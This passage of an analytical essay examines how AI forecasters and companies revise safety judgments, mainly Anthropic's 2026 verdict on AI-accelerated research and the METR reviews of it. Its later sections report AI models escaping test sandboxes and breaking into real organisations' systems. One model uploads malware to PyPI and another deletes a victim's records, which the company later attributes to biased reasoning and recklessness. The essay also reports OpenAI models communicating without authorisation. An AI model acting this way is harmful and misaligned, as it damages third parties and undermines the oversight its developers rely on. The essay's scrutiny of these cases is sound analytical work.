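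Christiano feared that punishing small revisions would lead people not to revise at all, and Mowshowitz agreed. An experienced tournament forecaster suggested instead making it normal to publish the reasoning along with the number, so that forecasters get some credit for their arguments. Bob would also find it easier to justify moving all the way to 50%, by citing the fact that changed his mind, than to invent an excuse for stopping at 70%. Mowshowitz accepted that this helps among people who are working together, but warned that every published reason gives a hostile reader something else to attack. AI companies publish long explanations for both kinds of reader, so a plaintiff's lawyer may quote an admission that a safety researcher appreciates.

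### Two camps that barely moved

If people resist changing their minds mainly because they want credit, they should revise more freely when their forecasts are anonymous. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, has run two projects relevant to this. In its 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 people exchanged arguments over several months. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments. The exchange did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

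The institute then ran a smaller adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Neither project published individual forecasts under people's names, so fear of public embarrassment cannot explain much of how little the forecasts moved, though pride in front of the other participants might explain a little.

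A more ordinary explanation is that most participants had probably weighed the main arguments before, so hearing them again gave them no new evidence. The two groups also had similar near-term expectations, so few events before 2030 would show which was right. One of the more promising tests was whether evaluators would find models that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Much of the dispute was about how soon AI might cause very bad outcomes. The groups differed far less on the probability of such outcomes over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%.

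Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a related point about test scores. Two people may both expect AI to take decades to match humans, one because she expects scores on standard tests to rise slowly, and the other because he thinks such scores are a poor guide to real ability. A jump in scores should change the first person's forecast but may reasonably leave the second's unchanged. Outsiders who see only the second person's forecast will think him stubborn.

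Some of the institute's later results were grounds for revision. In 2025 it compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. A reader who gave the two groups' views of AI progress even odds should have moved to about 79% in favour of the experts on that result alone. However, the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The two groups had also been about equally accurate across all subjects, so the result does not settle which group was right about extinction.

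Another of the institute's studies shows how forecasters can commit to a revision before the evidence exists. Besides estimating when AI would match top virology teams, the 46 experts mentioned earlier gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. When testing showed that it had, anyone could use the 1.5% estimate without waiting for the experts to admit that they had been wrong about the date.

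### How the forecasters behind *AI 2027* changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes forecasts under their authors' names and revises them often. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027, with human extinction as one possible ending. The project forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not directly how much harm it will do. But its estimate of the danger depends heavily on those dates, because if the abilities arrive early, there is less time to make the systems safe.

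In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of its estimates, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and three further updates followed that year. The dates below are medians, meaning the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to match or beat the best human specialists at almost any mental task by that date.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reasons given |
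|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Early models pointed to 2027 or 2028 for superhuman coding; Lifland allowed for errors in them |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence of AI slowing some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
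| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New methods based on programmers' speed-up and company revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the authors) | Same range | METR's estimate of faster AI progress at Anthropic |

Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the team published the *AI 2027* scenario. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the original year because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely one, and because changing the story would have been annoying. The most likely year can fall before the median if the forecaster thinks a long delay is possible. Few readers noticed the distinction, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the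 scenario to explain it.

By then the move to later dates had become news. The critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that national policy had been built on a fantasy, and that a White House adviser was angry at having been misled. In January 2026 a Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, compared the original date of 2027 with new dates of the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had in fact moved by about two and a half years. AI Futures Project complained that journalists had compared the old most likely year with a different statistic from the new model, and had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's opinion. It accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed the old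 medians or the new most likely year, and the model's website had shown Lifland's settings by default.

The reaction fits Bob's fears about changing his number. The project had said in April 2025 that it was very uncertain, yet critics treated a moderate revision as a retraction. The project kept revising anyway. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, announced plans for quarterly updates and moved the dates in the opposite direction, making them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence was METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of this length's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the task length he believed full automation of coding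 would require, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The team also checked its scenario against actual progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, which a later note raised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast dates only slightly but reported more confidence in them. That update was late because the team had been busy with other publications, the same lack of time that slows companies.

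The largest change came on November 10, five days after METR published its estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Even with his settings, the model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's figures implied. The forecasters said that the model had been wrong and listed possible explanations, but could not yet choose between them.

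This record is good on speed and openness but less clearly good on Nordhaus's test. Kokotajlo's published medians since 2018 moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. The direction changed only twice in ten opportunities, and so few changes would happen by chance about one time in 18 if each move were equally likely to go either way. Lifland's record shows a similar pattern. However, some of Kokotajlo's early figures are rough conversions from other forecasts, and the definition of the event he was forecasting varied. The median date can also drift later simply because another year has passed without the event, and good and bad news may have come in runs. At most, the pattern is a reason to suspect that each revision was somewhat too small.

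The revisions the project published in 2025 make it harder to argue that it was protecting its reputation or its cause. It wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and short timelines make that more urgent, so those revisions weakened its own case. The November 2026 revision strengthened the case and therefore deserves closer checking. A revision also has fewer consequences for the project than for a company, because a new date does not oblige the project to delay a product or add safeguards.

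### Surprise in November 2026

Other researchers had also expected less acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Writing a day after it appeared, Cotra thought it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

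Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt has revised his forecasts in both directions in posts published by Redwood Research. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. In a later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he moved back towards faster progress and explained his error. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check as on METR's standard tests, but the real figure seemed to be around 20 times.

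Mowshowitz was unimpressed by the general surprise. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their research was speeding up, and about six weeks earlier a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 50% or more. He welcomed a large revision in November but thought it also showed that the earlier estimate had been a mistake. He repeated this criticism in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), though he worried that some people were now going too far.

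Outside forecasters were late if they did not update at all until METR confirmed AI companies' claims of rapid progress, though they had a good reason to wait. AI companies gain from appearing to be ahead, so their claims deserve some skepticism, and METR's staff had seen internal data that nobody else could check. A careful forecaster might have updated partly on the companies' claims and the rest of the way once METR confirmed them.

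The economist Karthik Tadepalli made the opposite criticism. He had first written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but by November 22 he had publicly retreated from that position in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He argued that extra computing power for experiments could explain more of the acceleration than METR had allowed, and that staff had probably exaggerated how much AI helped them. He also noted that faster AI research is weak evidence about whether such AI would soon master everything else. People whose long timelines rest on doubts about that last step had no reason to shorten them.

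Tadepalli thought other people were updating too fast and called their updates "suspiciously asymmetric", while Mowshowitz thought most had updated too late. The next few revisions will help show which complaint is right. If the November forecasters keep shortening their timelines on little new evidence, they moved too little. If they soon have to lengthen them again, Tadepalli was right that they overreacted.

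## Anthropic's verdict on AI-accelerated research, February to November 2026

The METR estimate that surprised so many forecasters in November was also relevant to Anthropic's verdict, held since February, that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic reversed that verdict on November 10, 2026. By then, Anthropic and METR had between them published two risk reports, two reviews and an assessment, and Anthropic had filed three versions of a securities document. Together, these documents show roughly what Anthropic knew at each step and what it told the public.

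### What counts as crossing the threshold

Anthropic worries that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to manage it. Under the July 2026 version of its framework, Anthropic treats the threshold as met in either of two situations. In one, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the other, progress accelerates dramatically, which requires three things:

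- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. It has to compare the new rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
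- Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, and yearly gains multiply rather than add. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at twice the rate would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

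AI would have to make researchers far more than twice as productive to achieve this. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which equals three ordinary years of improvement in methods. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding new methods, so labour must speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. Tripling the pace of new methods would then require labour to be nine times as fast. Cotra's own estimate, which also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, is about ten times.

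Anthropic still regards the threshold as an early warning. According to a passage of the August report that Mowshowitz quotes, the company was most concerned about a year in which progress amounts to a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first definition, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was simpler. The working test, which took effect on February 24, was whether a model could fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic revised the definition on April 2, saying that the changes were mostly clarifications but that some were substantive, and revised it again on July 8.

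In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI merely offsetting a slowdown would not count toward the threshold, because the trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restored the old rate, AI would have doubled the pace of progress without any visible acceleration. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

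The July wording took effect one week before July 15, the cut-off date for the August risk report. The change probably did not decide the August verdict, though the timing invites suspicion, because the later dispute was about a visible acceleration rather than a hidden one. The change of baseline may have mattered more. If the fastest sustained rate before AI began to help was above the 2018–2024 average, the February test was easier to meet than the July one. Anthropic was open about changing the test, giving the new threshold its own heading in the introduction to the August report.

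### What Anthropic has to do once the threshold is met

Under the framework's plan for this point, Anthropic intends to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, and wants its staff to become better at breaking its safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programs. Its risk reports must cover progress on all this, subject to outside review. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that it concludes has crossed the threshold.

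Anthropic's verdict does not force it to pause, because the company promises to delay development only if certain conditions about its competitors also hold, such as having clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparable model. Under the framework in force before February, Anthropic had promised adequate safeguards whatever its rivals did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views, an Anthropic insider expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy.

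A verdict of "threshold met" therefore has milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier. Unlike the lenders who could lose an account by giving it a bad rating, Anthropic mainly takes on more work and scrutiny. It had also let METR review its reports before the framework required it to. The duties could still have encouraged delay, but only weakly.

### The February argument and METR's objections

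In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating the company's research, and that the resulting risk of catastrophe was very low, because the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher. The company's automated tests no longer gave much support to the claim about entry-level researchers. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. On another set, the model came close to the maximum on most tasks. Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

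That left the 16-person staff survey, in which an answer had been miscounted. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the survey asked whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen such answers would have been compatible with a chance of 1% or of 49%.

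Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly. People can misread a question in either direction, but Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers, so the exercise could only reduce their number. This resembles the uneven scrutiny that experimenters found among people defending a failing investment. METR had no reason to think the staff had felt strong pressure, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

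A more important objection from METR was that AI could speed up research dramatically without the full automation Anthropic had ruled out, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. METR recommended tracking leading indicators, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's methods and its spending on research. Six months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met because progress was accelerating, not because a model could replace its researchers.

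The review was also slow. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and published on May 8. It released two versions, one based on the report as it stood and one accounting for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, including to the miscounted answer. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February report nor METR's review covered, so METR's agreement that the risk was "very low" did not apply to Anthropic's best model.

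### August: a pace close to the limit

In August, Anthropic's verdict was still "threshold not met", but its evidence had changed a great deal since February, and its argument now rested much more on the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's finding that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but it thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

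Anthropic had firmer evidence that its models could not replace its researchers. It tested whether the models could find the root causes of problems its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased model scored highest, at 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a replacement for its research staff would score about 85%. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that other evaluations, the company's clearest, had saturated and no longer registered gains.

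Staff estimates did not contradict the verdict. In a March poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. By Cotra's rule, and ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, quadrupling the speed of labour would double the pace of new methods. In a year, methods would then contribute a factor of 9 and computing power a factor of 3, for a total of 27, or one and a half ordinary years of progress. Even if the staff were right, Anthropic would have been short of the threshold in March.

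Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was a much closer call in July. On November 5 METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared a private version of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. As Zinner recounts, METR calculated from figures in the private version that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

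"Less than a factor of 2" is as true of 1.1 as it is of 1.97. In Anthropic's own example, a year at 1.97 times the normal rate is worth a factor of about 76, compared with 81 at the threshold. Anthropic could have written "nearly twice", which would have given competitors hardly any more information but shown readers that the verdict could easily change. Anthropic may not have calculated the 1.97 before METR did, though it had good reason to, since it was judging itself against a threshold of 2.

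### METR's estimate of a doubling

The same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR staff had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

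METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Weighing this with other evidence, METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that neither 1.3 nor 3 times would be surprising.

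*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' are. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, so they may not show how fast AI is improving at messier work.

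METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Two honest readers could reach different verdicts from that 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI explains 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress is then twice as fast as it used to be, but only about 1.67 times as fast as it would be now without AI. Anthropic's definition calls for both comparisons, so a strict reader could say the company has not quite met it. But the definition also requires AI to explain only a *substantial part* of the doubling, which suggests a looser reading. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

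Redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle this. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore debate the index but cannot check METR's explanation of the cause. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so full publication might not end the argument.

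### Three filings in 16 days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company doing this in the United States files a registration document called an S-1, and investors can sue if the S-1 is materially misleading. Zinner compared the passage about accelerating research in three versions of Anthropic's S-1. A system card came out between the second and third versions.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
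|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed in the past to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models |

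The last two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about a trend. In the second amendment, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Two days later, Zinner could find no announcement of the new verdict in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

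Basing the verdict on expectations is sensible in principle because, as Anthropic noted in the filing, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time test scores show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it, so a company that waits for the scores will take precautions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing it, and METR said that redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things.

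Because the verdict is about future models, it also leaves unclear whether outside review is required. Review becomes compulsory when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had not said that any existing model had done so.

### Delay or reasonable caution

Anthropic changed its verdict 88 days after Axios reported on the August assessment and 118 days after the July 15 cut-off. Whether that was slow depends largely on what the company expected in the summer.

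The case that Anthropic was slow starts from the words "observe or expect". Since July 8 at the latest, expecting a doubling had been enough to meet the threshold. In August, Anthropic's private figures were close to a doubling, and it believed that AI was helping to sustain the pace. It would have needed a reason to think that the next few models would not push the figure past 2. It may have had one, such as doubt about how much of the acceleration AI had caused, but if it expected later evidence to show a doubling, it should have said so in August.

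Critics have suggested commercial motives for softer safety promises. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic dropped its binding promise to pause, raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous. The order of events is weak evidence of motive, and the criticism is about the framework, not this verdict. A stock market listing also creates incentives both for and against reporting faster progress. News that a threshold for dangerous progress is near could bring restrictions that investors dislike, but many investors would welcome news that a company's research is moving twice as fast. The risk of lawsuits is a reason to disclose, and may help explain why the new verdict first appeared in a securities filing.

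Competition explains the redactions better than it explains the timing. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors copy its methods, while knowing only that it had crossed the threshold would help them much less.

Anthropic may simply have been reasonably cautious. The data were ambiguous, and most specialists who saw them, inside and outside the company, thought the threshold had not been crossed in July. Anthropic also acted in ways that would make little sense if it had wanted to hide the acceleration. METR's staff started work there two days before Axios reported on the August risk report, so the company probably knew that outsiders would soon compare its public wording with the private figures. It also had the right to redact the 1.97 from METR's review but did not.

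However, the Argentine loan officers also became more accurate when they knew someone else would soon see their accounts. If METR's presence prompted Anthropic to re-examine its verdict, the company may have been somewhat inclined to delay revising it until outside scrutiny overcame that inclination. The public record cannot show whether Anthropic would have made the same revision in November without METR.

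Other incentives favour declaring the threshold met early. Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of AI companies, was grateful for the August report and thought somewhat better of Anthropic because it had voluntarily disclosed alarming things. The company also wants regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that slowing AI development, if that were possible, would "likely be a good thing". Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development strengthens that argument. So the November verdict deserves the same scrutiny as the August one, especially since METR would not have been surprised if the true figure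 were 1.3.

On the available evidence, the August wording is easier to fault than the verdict. "Not met" was a defensible reading of uncertain data, and Anthropic replaced it fairly quickly by the standards of the banks and rating agencies described earlier. But the pace was just short of the threshold, and readers could not tell from the wording how close it was.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

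Anthropic's internal forecasts, with their dates, would be the most useful evidence. If its July forecasts already implied a doubling, Anthropic had met the threshold under its own definition and the August verdict was wrong when published. If the forecasts first implied a doubling in October, the revision was prompt. METR or another evaluator could report which was the case without publishing the forecasts.

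Drafts of the August report would show whether anyone had proposed wording such as "nearly twice" and why it was dropped. The reason may have been innocent. For instance, the authors may have distrusted the calculation. Applying the February, April and July definitions to the same data would show whether the rewording had postponed the verdict. If all three give the same date, little would support the suspicion about the July change.

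If better data later put the acceleration at a lower figure, such as 1.4, the time taken to withdraw "met" would be another test of why the company delayed adopting it. A company that was merely cautious about noisy evidence should take about as long to withdraw the verdict as it took to adopt it, while one that delayed because the verdict was unwelcome would probably withdraw it much faster.

Anthropic's framework requires a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. If the company submits it to a full outside review and reports real progress on the security and monitoring work, that will suggest that the duties had not held it back. If it argues that no existing model has crossed the threshold, so the review is optional, the suspicion of delay will be harder to dismiss.

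## Other cases in which AI companies revised a safety judgment

Anthropic and OpenAI revised several other safety judgments between June and November 2026. Most of these cases are easier to interpret than the verdict on accelerated research because the new evidence was less ambiguous. They involve two kinds of delay, one before anyone at the company notices the evidence and one between noticing it and publishing a revision. A company's wish to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit directly lengthens only the second delay, though it can also make the company reluctant to look for evidence.

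### Three break-ins and a first explanation

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

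Anthropic made the incidents public on July 30, six days after identifying them. The earliest dated from April, so almost all the delay came before anyone looked for them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic had started the search because of a competitor's bad news, and it urged other companies to check their own records.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure in the test set-up than to an alignment failure, because the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. Its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

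### A misalignment rating raised because of uncertainty

On August 14, two weeks after disclosing the incidents, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". On June 25, it had corrected the risk rating in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. The mismatch looks like an ordinary drafting error, but someone who read only the summaries would have seen the rating fall and then rise within two months.

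Anthropic attributed the August change to "increased uncertainty" after the incident disclosures. The Next Web distinguishes this from new evidence, but the two overlap here. Part of Anthropic's case was that it would notice if its models were behaving very badly, and Mowshowitz objected that it had not noticed these break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

A monitoring failure is evidence about risk because it makes the earlier lack of alerts less reassuring. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and monitoring then finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.2% if monitoring would catch such a fault 90% of the time, but only to about 1% if it would catch it half the time. An assessor who assumed the 90% rate and then learns it is 50% would raise the estimate about fivefold, even if the model has done nothing new.

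The change was controversial inside Anthropic. The company had given Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it review a draft of the August report. According to The Next Web, the review disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the rating, and it criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have dealt with some of them more fully given more time, but it kept to its schedule and published the report. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but Anthropic also published the review, so its decision to keep to the schedule fits a shortage of time better than a wish to hide the problem.

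The new rating seems to have cost Anthropic little beyond unwelcome headlines. Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

### The explanation changes

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment of the incidents and withdrew much of its July explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the original records, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The main reason for optimism in July had been the newest model's decision to stop, but that may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

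Anthropic now saw biased reasoning and recklessness in the incidents, both of which are forms of misalignment. In biased reasoning, a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. Recklessness is a willingness to pursue the task even if this could do harm. The company conceded that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had said. It still regarded the incidents as severe examples of known faults rather than a new kind.

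The reported facts had also changed. While assembling records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth break-in, from January, then came to light. The September account also mentions that one model deleted a victim's records, which the July account omitted.

Anthropic already had much of the evidence for the harsher reading in July. Its first account quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that uploading the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, and described how far the model then went to upload it. The company drew the conclusion more favorable to its model and used it to distinguish its incidents from OpenAI's. But it also called the account provisional and had begun arranging an outside review. Waiting for the experiments would have kept the break-ins secret for at least another month. Anthropic could have published the facts in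 July without settling on a cause, which would have given it less to retract.

In a letter dated August 10, members of Congress requested the incident logs and asked about possible negligence (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter, on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said it failed to fully answer most of the questions, including whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents.

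It is hard to say how much this pressure contributed to the September revision. Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments in its August reply, before the second letter, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on August 31 that an in-depth analysis was under way. But by then the company had received the first letter and knew that METR would examine the transcripts.

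Casar also pointed to a delay at OpenAI, where an internal team had seen the models' unauthorised communication by late May but nobody told more senior staff that it was significant. A company can therefore have evidence for weeks without it reaching anyone with the authority to revise an assessment, even if nobody decides to suppress it.

### Eleven months without weapons filters

Anthropic's August report also corrected its February one. The company uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, these filters did not run from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging that would have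 flagged the traffic for review.

Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated people Anthropic worries about. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it published.

Anthropic used another Claude model to check every message people sent during the period for signs that anyone had exploited the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but now thinks it more likely that other such gaps exist.

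The gap closed in April, and Anthropic disclosed it about four months later, in its August risk report. Some of that time was well used, since announcing only that the filters had been off would have left readers guessing about the consequences. Anthropic probably also waited because the August report was the next of its periodic risk reports. But it didn't need to wait for one. It amends system cards between risk reports, as it did in June, and it disclosed the July break-ins within a week.

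It is unclear who found the gap. In April an outsider told Anthropic about a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, and Anthropic cut off that access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The tip may have led the company to check its filters, but The Next Web does not connect the two.

Another weapons verdict, on novel weapons, stayed the same after Anthropic narrowed the threshold in May. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous people. The August report found that Anthropic's models may give relevant people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding might have required Anthropic to change its verdict. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to follow a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count,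 and to make it much harder to loosen a rule while a case is pending.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two upper levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In June OpenAI judged that its model GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical for cybersecurity. In tests on two web browsers, the model had found bugs and some components of an attack, but had not put together a complete working attack by itself.

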